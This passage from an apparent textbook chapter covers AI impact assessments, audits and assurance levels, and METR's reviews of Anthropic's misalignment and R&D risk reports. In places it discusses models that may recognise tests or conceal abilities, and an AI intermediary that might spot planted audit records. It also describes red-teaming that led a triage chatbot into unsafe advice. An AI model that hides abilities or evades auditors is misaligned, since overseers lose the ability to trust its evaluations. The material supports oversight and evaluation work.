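A single trial can't establish that relationship, particularly one in which participants switched freely between models. Establishing it would take several trials with models of differing ability, and the relationship could still change as people get better at using AI. Even a new user interface could raise or lower uplift, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Evaluators would therefore need to repeat the trials periodically, especially when a new model scores well outside the range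 of models already tested with people.

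## Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a structured account, usually made before deployment, of whom a system may affect, how it may affect them, and what the planned response is. It can begin while the system is still a plan, whereas benchmarks, red-teaming and user studies all need a working system.

Suppose a government office wants a language model to summarise applications for disability benefits, so that case workers can read one page instead of forty. A full assessment would have eight steps:

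1. Describe the system and its purpose. The model writes summaries, and a case worker makes each decision.
2. Identify the people it may affect. Besides applicants, these include their carers and the case workers.
3. Forecast harms and benefits. A summary might omit the one symptom that qualifies someone, but faster reading could shorten the wait for everybody.
4. Judge how severe and how likely each effect is. Wrongly losing a year's income is severe, though the office may not yet know how often it would happen.
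5. Choose mitigations. Case workers must read the full file before refusing anyone.
6. Assign responsibility. A named manager checks a sample of refusals every month.
7. Publish the assessment or file it with a regulator.
8. Revisit it when the model, the task or the evidence changes.

The office could do all of this without prompting the model. Watkins, Moss and colleagues point out in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that assessments made in advance rest on existing information, which can include earlier uses and test results. The office still has to forecast what would happen to people with the system and without it. If case workers already miss a crucial symptom in one file in twenty, a model that reduces this to one in thirty is an improvement, but a test of the model's summaries can't show that by itself. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) call such comparisons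 "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor" in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*.

An impact assessment also differs from an audit. In its assessment, the office states what it expects and promises, whereas an auditor checks evidence against criteria. An auditor could later take 200 refusals and check the logs to see whether the case worker had opened the full file. If the office had promised only "appropriate human oversight", the auditor would have much less to check.

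### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A tool that summarises benefit applications would probably need an assessment.

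The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. Up to 55 of the risk points come from questions about data, and up to 52 from questions about the system's effects, such as those on people and the environment. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final percentage places the system in one of four impact levels: little to none (up to 25%), moderate (26% to 50%), high (51% to 75%) or very high (above 75%). The level determines the department's duties, such as the type of peer review and how far people must be involved in decisions.

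A single mitigation point can change the impact level. Suppose the benefits office's system scores 95 for risk, which is 56% of 169 and therefore high impact. It stays at that level with 59 mitigation points, but a 60th earns the deduction, which lowers the score to about 81, or 48%, and makes the system moderate impact. The consultation questions are worth only 10 points in total, so on the scoring alone a department could earn the deduction without any of those points.

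An odd rule also has departments choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unconfirmed safeguard earns no points. But it is not cautious for risk questions, because a department that has bought a language model and knows little about it may get a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found problems.

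Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, then publish the final version. They must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. These duties come from government policy and cover the federal government's own systems. Canada still has no general AI law, according to Chambers' legal guide *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026).

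### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The original text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, requires impact assessments from deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than from its developer. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out an assessment before using most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their purpose. Companies that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions must also carry one out.

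Before first use, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and how people will oversee the system. It must also say what it will do if those harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. The assessment does not produce a score, and the deployer is not required to describe benefits. The deployer then sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

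As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems in service by then are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

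The same regulation made it easier to reuse the data protection impact assessment that European privacy law already requires for some uses of personal data. The original Article 27 said that the new assessment should "complement" this document. Deployers may now cross-refer to it or copy in the relevant parts. EDRi, a coalition of digital rights groups that opposed the whole regulation, accepts this in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) where the two assessments cover the same ground, but fears that deployers will declare the privacy document sufficient and skip the rest. The benefits office, for example, could encrypt every file and still deny people money because of bad summaries.

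| | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | Federal departments | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
| When | Start of design, and again before production | Before first use |
| Result | A score and an impact level | Written answers |
| Who receives it | The public | The market surveillance authority |
| Consultation | Earns mitigation points | Optional for affected groups |
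| Status in December 2026 | In force | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

The entry on EU consultation comes from the Act's preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate.

Organisations outside these rules can use ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025 that gives guidance on assessing how AI systems and their foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups and society (ISO, 2025). It is meant for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI, and it shows how to fit the assessment into their existing risk management (IEC, 2025). The standard recommends assessments throughout a system's life, whereas the EU duty applies to first use, with later updates. An organisation that says it followed ISO/IEC 42005 has described its method, but it has not shown that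 the system's impact is acceptable, because the standard only offers guidance.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf and colleagues compared impact assessments across several fields and concluded that "impacts" are constructed by the people who carry out and judge the assessment. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Organisations can compare and act on harms only after turning them into something standard that they can record.
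2. What they record is a proxy for the harm. An environmental assessment measures pollutants in a river, for example, and not illness among the people who drink from it.
3. Choosing the proxy is an exercise of power, and the people who suffer most usually have the least say.
4. If the organisation being assessed also judges the result, nobody outside can make it choose a better proxy or change its plans.
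5. An organisation can therefore follow its assessment procedure faithfully and still miss the harm.

Their main example is an assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which the company commissioned in 2018. The consultants worked from international lists of human rights and found that Facebook's activities had affected several of these rights, including the right to security. One impact they recorded was that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that incited violence. Metcalf and colleagues found no mention in the assessment of the refugee crisis, in which some 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. Critics accused Facebook of playing a "key role" in the conflict.

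One reply is that every measurement involves such choices. The medical benchmark NOHARM counts omitting an urgent test as harm, a choice that made its results more useful. Metcalf and colleagues would agree, since they write that "constructed" is not the opposite of "real" and recommend choosing impacts as close as possible to the harms. For example, a river's pollutant level is a good proxy for harm if doctors can show how much of the pollutant makes people ill.

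The reply therefore rebuts the claim that impact assessments are arbitrary, but it doesn't address the complaint about power. Researchers who dislike NOHARM's definition of harm can write another benchmark and run it on the same models, but someone applying for disability benefits can't redo the office's assessment and may not know it exists. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) proposes that developers submit their assessments to a government agency. The agency would require public consultation, make developers address harms they could reduce, and publish parts of the documents. That would give people outside the organisation a way to challenge its choice of impacts.

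### Assessments in practice

One of Canada's published assessments shows how far an official account can be from the concerns of the people affected. It covers a tool that sorts visitor visa applications using a decision tree, a much simpler technique than generative AI. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the assessment with posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada.

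The immigration department rated the tool's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". One reason it gave was that the tool can only approve an applicant's eligibility, while officers make every refusal. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long explanation, and the department had not published many of the supporting documents. It said the algorithm was not difficult to explain, but gave little detail about the information the tool used to sort people.

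On Reddit, applicants traded guesses about how much money they needed in the bank and compared waiting times that sometimes exceeded a year. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and worried that another refusal would hurt their future chances. The posts don't show that the sorting tool caused a refusal or a delay. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and only about 5% of the posts fell into the topics specific to visitor visas. But the posts do suggest an impact that is easy to overlook when considering only refusals. A tool that speeds up simple applications may also affect who waits longest, and a long wait can cause someone to lose a job or miss a family visit.

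European organisations may be unprepared for the wider assessment that the AI Act requires. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts about high-risk AI in five countries. Providers generally knew about risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many had not considered other rights. For instance, makers of tools that assess children's reading often did not consider how the tools might affect the right to education. Many also relied on human oversight as a safeguard, though the overseers may trust the system too much or miss its mistakes.

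Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports 38 interviews, which is too few to estimate how common these gaps are. The interviews still make EDRi's worry more plausible. If organisations understand privacy much better than other rights, using the privacy assessment as a shortcut will tend to leave out the rights they assess worst.

A system may avoid assessment if its provider argues that it is not high-risk because it performs only a simple or preparatory task, such as file handling. A provider might claim this for a system that summarises benefit applications, but FRA warns that such systems can still affect people's rights if they produce inaccurate results. Providers who claim this exemption must still register the system, but EDRi notes that since the 2026 changes, the public entry no longer has to include their reasons.

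### When nobody knows the uses in advance

An impact assessment starts from a system's purpose, but a general-purpose model can serve many purposes. Its developer can't know that a benefits office will use it for summaries, or who applies there. The EU deals with this by making the deployer responsible for the assessment, since the deployer knows the applicants, though it may know little about the model.

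The deployer then depends on information from the developer. Under the 2026 amendments, if one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should make that change. Another rule requires suppliers to agree in writing what information and access they will give the provider of a high-risk system, but an office that starts using an ordinary chatbot subscription may have no such agreement.

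A developer can still assess foreseeable groups of uses, as ISO/IEC 42005 suggests. For a chatbot, these might include medical questions and homework, and the assessment could identify which patients or pupils are most at risk and what to test first. It seems reasonable to call this an impact assessment if it identifies uses and the people they affect. A list of possible model errors that doesn't identify who they would harm is only a list of hazards. Even a good assessment will miss some uses, so the developer has to revisit it as evidence from real use emerges.

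### Reports on catastrophic risk

Some developers publish reports on whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. These developers follow most of the eight steps. They describe the model, forecast harms, judge their likelihood and severity, and list safeguards, but they don't normally consult the people who would be harmed.

A lack of consultation alone can't disqualify such a report as an impact assessment, because consultation is optional in the EU's instrument too. The report is better described as an impact assessment limited to a few extreme harms. It relies unusually heavily on tests of the model because there is little past experience of such catastrophes to learn from.

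The public mostly can't judge whether a model gives useful help with a virus. But the report also involves a decision about how much risk is acceptable in return for the model's benefits, and technical expertise does not entitle a company to make that decision for everyone else. Although a catastrophe would affect everyone, it would not affect everyone equally, so there are particular people to consult. A country with few hospital beds could lose more in an epidemic than a richer one, and gain less from the model.

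If the company also decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release, it is judging its own assessment, an arrangement that Metcalf and colleagues criticise. Its report may be good evidence of what the model can do, but it is much weaker evidence that the people exposed to the risk would accept it.

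## Audits and the assurance they give

In an audit, someone outside a company checks what it has said or done, then reports to people who can't check for themselves. Suppose a developer tells its insurer that, since 1 March, a filter has screened every conversation on its service for requests to help make biological weapons. A red team could find out how hard the filter is to fool, but not whether it was running in April. An auditor could check that in the developer's logs.

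*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological weapons.

An audit has five parts, and each one prevents a particular failure.

| Part | In the example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim or standard | The filter has screened every conversation since 1 March | The auditor has nothing to confirm or refute |
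| Criteria fixed beforehand | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations may lack a filter record | The two sides can agree afterwards that any gap was acceptable |
| Evidence | Logs that the auditor draws, the history of settings, interviews | The auditor repeats the developer's account |
| A qualified auditor | Engineers who can tell a working filter from one that only writes log entries | Errors go unnoticed |
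| A conclusion for someone who will rely on it | A signed opinion for the insurer | Nobody outside can act on the result |

ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use for this kind of work, lists much the same elements and distinguishes two strengths of conclusion. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state an opinion, for instance that the filter ran as claimed. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and says only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is false. As with any clean result, the value of limited assurance depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked.

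The criteria determine how much evidence the auditor needs. By the rule of three, the insurer's auditor would have to draw about 30,000 conversations at random and find a filter record for each before concluding that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations lack a record. The sample must also cover the whole service. If the filter failed only in the phone app and the developer supplied only the website's logs, no sample of those logs would reveal the failure.

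### Kinds of audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit covers the developer's procedures, such as who can stop a release when a test goes badly. A model audit covers the model itself, before the developer adapts it to particular uses. An application audit covers a product built on the model, such as the benefits office's summariser, and its effects over time.

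Under the proposal, auditors would coordinate the three kinds of audit, because a model auditor can't foresee every use and an application auditor usually can't see how the developer trained the model. This depends on someone passing the findings along. If the benefits office's auditor has no right to read the model audit, the office may pay to repeat tests, or wrongly assume that someone has already run them.

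Audits also differ in whether the company agreed to them. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues contrast auditors a company employs or contracts with outsiders, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups, who investigate without its consent. A contracted auditor usually checks compliance with a rule or policy the company accepts, while an outsider can investigate a harm the company would prefer not to discuss and publish the findings.

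In the best-known outside investigation, which concerned older software, the news organisation ProPublica used public records in 2016 to study COMPAS, a program that predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher-risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because they used different criteria for fairness. Nobody had settled beforehand which criterion COMPAS had to meet, so although ProPublica exposed a serious problem, it could not find COMPAS compliant or non-compliant.

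Companies can also easily shut outsiders out. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data donated by volunteers. Raji and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for outside auditors, along with accreditation and a body to oversee them. Those reforms would help with generative AI, but an outsider would still struggle to audit the filter in the opening example because the relevant logs exist only inside the company.

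### How much the auditor takes on trust

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about the filter but deserve very different amounts of confidence if one read the developer's summary and the other drew the logs directly from the servers. Brundage and colleagues created the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers this difference. At each higher level, the auditor accepts fewer of the company's statements without checking them and examines more of the company.

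AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice the paper identified in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. In the filter example, the auditor might test the filter and read logs that the company exported, trusting that the export is complete. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. The auditor might now extract the logs directly and interview the engineers, but would still trust the company not to have hidden a whole system.

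Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than about a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-3 the auditor assumes even less, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out deception, the auditor would need to know that the model being tested is the one customers use, that nobody has altered the logs, and that the company isn't running another model in another data centre. Reading more documents can't establish this, because a company willing to deceive could falsify them. The auditor would need tamper-resistant records of what the company's chips are doing, designed not to reveal trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues call for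 research and early trials to develop such methods.

Even a well-founded conclusion can mislead if readers apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for judging the whole from one part or a simplified picture. They divide the sources of risk into digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and an error can arise in any of these. For example, the auditor might correctly confirm that the filter screened every public conversation, and the insurer might then conclude that the developer's technology won't help anyone build a weapon. The insurer could still be wrong, because staff might be using an unfiltered version internally, thieves might copy the model from a poorly guarded server, or a sales manager might turn the filter off for a large customer.

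One remedy is to audit the whole company, but that is expensive and slow. A cheaper one is to write down what the conclusion assumes. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. The auditor's opinion could state that it covers only the public service and expires if anyone changes the filter's settings. This would not reduce the risk from the unfiltered internal version, but the insurer would know to ask about that version.

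### The case for deep access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries and read replies will miss too much. For example, a model that declines every question about growing a dangerous virus may lack the knowledge, or may have it but refuse to share it. An auditor with white-box access can briefly train the model to stop refusing and see whether it then gives correct instructions. The difference matters if someone might steal the weights, because they could do the same training.

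White-box access also makes searching for failures more efficient. An attacker who can only query the model has to guess which changes to a prompt will bring it closer to a harmful reply, while a program with access to the weights can calculate which changes are most promising. Auditors can also attack the model's internal signals directly, or study them for signs that the model recognises a test, as Anthropic's own investigators do.

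Casper and colleagues add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data, code, deployment details and the results of the company's own evaluations. For many audits, this may be the more useful kind of access. An auditor could not tell from the weights that a filter was off in April. An auditor who knows which tests the developer ran and abandoned can also judge how selective its published results are.

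Their paper bases its argument on what each method makes possible. It doesn't compare matched audits with and without deep access, so it doesn't show how many more problems the deeper ones would find. Methods for reading a model's internals are also still imperfect, and auditors may misinterpret the results. The case for deep access is still persuasive when auditors claim that something is absent, because a model's replies can conceal an ability. An auditor trying to show that a failure is possible may need only an ordinary user account.

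Developers have good reasons to limit access. Model weights are valuable to thieves, attackers could use details of safeguards to evade them, and competitors would like to know how a company trains its models. Each additional person with access also increases the risk of a leak. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and cites information about computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive material.

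Several arrangements let auditors learn more without taking sensitive material away. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests over a remote connection, while the weights stay on the developer's computers, or work in secure rooms on site. Brundage and colleagues add that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive records under a strict confidentiality agreement. If some records are too sensitive even for them, an AI system could read those records and give the auditors a summary or analysis.

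Auditors also need a reason to trust an AI intermediary, particularly if the developer built it. They could test it by planting known problems in a set of records and checking whether its summary mentions them. That would catch an AI that often overlooks problems, but perhaps not one that recognises the planted records.

Anthropic has chosen a more direct method, announcing in October 2026 that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on more limited terms, and one of those reviews shows how much an evaluator can learn from a document.

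### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues among other things that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of goals a model's developer did not intend. The previous report rated this risk "very low". Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims, most of which concern how likely dangerous misalignment is, whether a misaligned model could do harm without being caught, and how well the company's safeguards would limit the damage. It considers known misalignment separately from misalignment it may have missed, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately from the pervasive kind.

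Anthropic calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Its argument therefore depends heavily on that misalignment being absent. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more material for two earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it had redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials from the company. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk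 of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), it had an unredacted report and further materials.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on confidence in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

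How long their agreement remains useful depends on the reason for it. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1%. If its successor is no better aligned but would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned, the risk rises to 2%. Evidence of limited ability has to be gathered again for every stronger model, whereas good evidence of alignment might have carried over to the successor, at least in part.

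Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report on a later METR assessment, gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A conclusion based on what July's models could do therefore becomes outdated sooner than it would have a few years ago.

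METR had previously agreed with Anthropic, but for different reasons. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the research in question.

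The most useful finding in both reviews is that Anthropic's evidence did not justify its confidence, and a reader who saw only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would miss it. Anthropic may have been right about the risk both times. But if its methods would have produced the same answer for a more dangerous model, its next report deserves less trust.

### Was it an audit?

The misalignment review had several features of an audit. It addressed a definite claim, was written by people who know the field, and reached a published conclusion that others could use, but it lacked most of the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's account of its monitoring unconvincing, but they didn't check it against the monitoring records. There was also no outside standard for how much evidence a claim of low risk requires, so they had to use their own judgement.

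METR's work is better described as an expert review of a safety argument than as frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, because METR lacked deep access. But METR did examine whether the figures in the report supported its conclusion. A compliance auditor with full access could have skipped that question and only confirmed that every figure matched the company's records.

Two further reviews, published in November, had access closer to that of an audit. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. This work produced the estimate of faster progress and informed METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again agreed that the risk had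 been low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The deeper investigation gave the public less evidence to check than the lightweight misalignment review, which Anthropic did not redact. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

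An investigation can still be an audit when some of the evidence is redacted. Investors, for example, rarely see the invoices behind a company's audited accounts. But the more evidence a company withholds, the more the public depends on the auditor's competence and independence.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

In finance, the company being audited usually pays the auditor. The best-known failure of this arrangement is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work and about $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing both if it upset Enron.

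An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides better evidence than any single scandal. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a new system. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

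The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the payment method alone. Auditing pollution in Gujarat is also very different from auditing AI safety. But the auditors were measuring a physical quantity with a legal limit, which should leave less room for a favourable judgement than deciding whether a model's risk is "low". If paid auditors skewed even those results, AI auditors who depend on developers for income will probably be more tempted to skew theirs.

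METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, though it received free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic says its evaluators should be independent of the company and hold no equity in it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. US rules for financial auditors generally forbid such close business relationships between an auditor and its client.

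In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR also fails the accountants' test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

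Social ties don't show that METR softened its findings, and its reviews contain criticism that no company would have chosen to publish. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and METR knows this. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six embedded evaluators. A team of that size also can't look at everything in a large company, so somebody has to choose what to leave out.

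That choice of scope can matter as much as the payment. In the misalignment review, METR assessed an argument Anthropic had made about threats Anthropic had selected. Jurkovic and colleagues could object to gaps in the argument, but if a report omits a risk, a reviewer can easily overlook it too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to widen the scope when problems emerge. An embedded team is better placed to do this, provided it can investigate what it notices without first asking permission.

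Control over publication can bias what the public learns even when every review is honest. If outside experts write five favourable reviews and five critical ones, and developers veto four of the critical ones, readers will see five favourable reviews and one critical one. Anthropic had the right to veto the misalignment review but didn't use it. Boero reports that under the terms announced in October, METR's embedded evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto.

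METR also has the right to disclose when Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depend on the missing material. This right is valuable, and using it reveals none of the developer's secrets. In the example of the ten reviews, readers would interpret the favourable ones very differently if they knew that four were missing. Brundage and colleagues propose other safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

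### What the law requires

Most of the arrangements described so far are voluntary. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models and document adversarial testing. It doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

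The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further, since developers who sign it agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search early enough and can't find anyone qualified. The outside evaluators assess the model, so this is not an audit of the company.

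The AI Act also doesn't generally require outside audits of high-risk applications. For most of them, including systems that help decide on public benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices.

Europe's clearest example of a true audit duty is in a different law, the Digital Services Act. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous twelve months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't stay for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The duty covers a chatbot only if it is part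 of such a platform or search engine, or counts as one itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law as enacted sets no minimum, so a developer could truthfully report very little involvement. But it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives an auditor's findings some legal weight if they contradict a published claim. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended to resemble California's law, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. The state's best-known audit requirement is in New York City's much narrower law on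 bias in hiring software.

These laws require evaluation and disclosure more often than audits. A developer can comply with most of them without giving any outsider the logs needed to check its claims. Companies that signed the White House accord on superintelligence in 2026 pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but a pledge to work with an auditor does not determine what the auditor will examine.

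### Auditing without agreed standards

A sceptic could object that it is too early to require audits, because there is no agreed definition of a safe AI developer. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful safety and security standards and strong incentives to meet them. Without them, two competent auditors could disagree about the same company, and the company could hire the one it expected to be more lenient.

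Auditors can check a specific claim without a general standard. For example, they can check whether a filter ran on every conversation since 1 March. But developers choose which claims to make, and one that expects an audit may replace a specific claim like this with a vague one, such as "robust, industry-leading safeguards", that nobody could falsify. Regulators could prevent this by specifying which facts developers must state, and they could do so long before anyone agrees on how safe a system must be.

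The history of accounting offers some support for starting early. British law made audits compulsory for companies in 1900, but the profession didn't issue its first formal accounting standard until 1971. Audits were possible in the meantime, but figures could vary a great deal. In 1967, the electrical company AEI forecast a profit of £10 million while resisting a takeover by GEC. After the takeover, the new owners reported a loss of £4.5 million for the same year. AEI's former auditors attributed about £5 million of the difference to matters of fact and £9.5 million to matters of judgement. The embarrassment helped persuade the profession to write standards.

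AI auditors may learn from experience in the same way, but seventy years is a long time to wait, and people can disagree more about these auditors' judgements than about the value of unsold stock. Writing detailed standards too soon also causes problems. A rule requiring developers to pass BBQ, the bias benchmark that partly measures reasoning, would have given them an incentive to improve their scores whether or not their models became less biased. Brundage and colleagues warn against letting audits become a "checkbox exercise". A reasonable compromise is to fix the question and the threshold before the audit and let the auditor choose the tests.

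The Gujarat experiment worked partly because a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Another team could recheck an AI auditor's finding about a filter in much the same way. But if METR and another group disagreed about whether Anthropic's misalignment risk was "low", a third team could not settle it with a comparable measurement.

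## How the types depend on one another

Each type of evaluation can get its inputs from another type. A red team needs harms to search for, a benchmark needs test items, and a field test needs a failure to measure. An auditor can check only the evidence that someone has gathered, and that person had to know what to look for.

An invented example, with made-up figures, shows how the types of evaluation depend on one another. A regional health service wants a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and advises them to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital.

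### One assistant, from plan to use

The health service starts with an impact assessment. The service expects 200,000 conversations a month, about 2,000 of them involving an emergency. It lists eleven severe harms, the worst of which is telling someone with an emergency to wait, and identifies groups at particular risk, such as people writing in a second language. Without this list, the red team would have to choose its own targets and might spend its time on minor failures, such as getting the chatbot to swear.

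A red team of nurses, interpreters and former patients holds 900 conversations in which they pretend to have an emergency. In 46 of them, the assistant tells the tester to wait. In most of these failures, the tester mentions the alarming symptom late, suggests a harmless cause ("probably something I ate"), or describes pain with an idiom translated from another language. The health service had foreseen the harm but not these ways of causing it. Without red-teaming, it might have taken its test questions from textbooks, where patients describe their symptoms in full.

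A red team can also correct the list of risks it started from. For example, the conference exercise that Kennedy and colleagues describe tested NIST's list of AI risks as well as the software. In its ARIA pilot, NIST asked red-teamers whether they had produced any harmful results outside the scenario they were given.

Next, clinicians turn the three patterns into 400 emergency test cases, because if the developers corrected only the 46 failed conversations, the assistant might learn those wordings and still fail on others. The clinicians add 400 harmless cases that look similar, so the assistant can't score well by telling everyone to go to hospital. Other developers can reuse red-team findings too. According to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, Anthropic published one red team's attacks to help people test other models.

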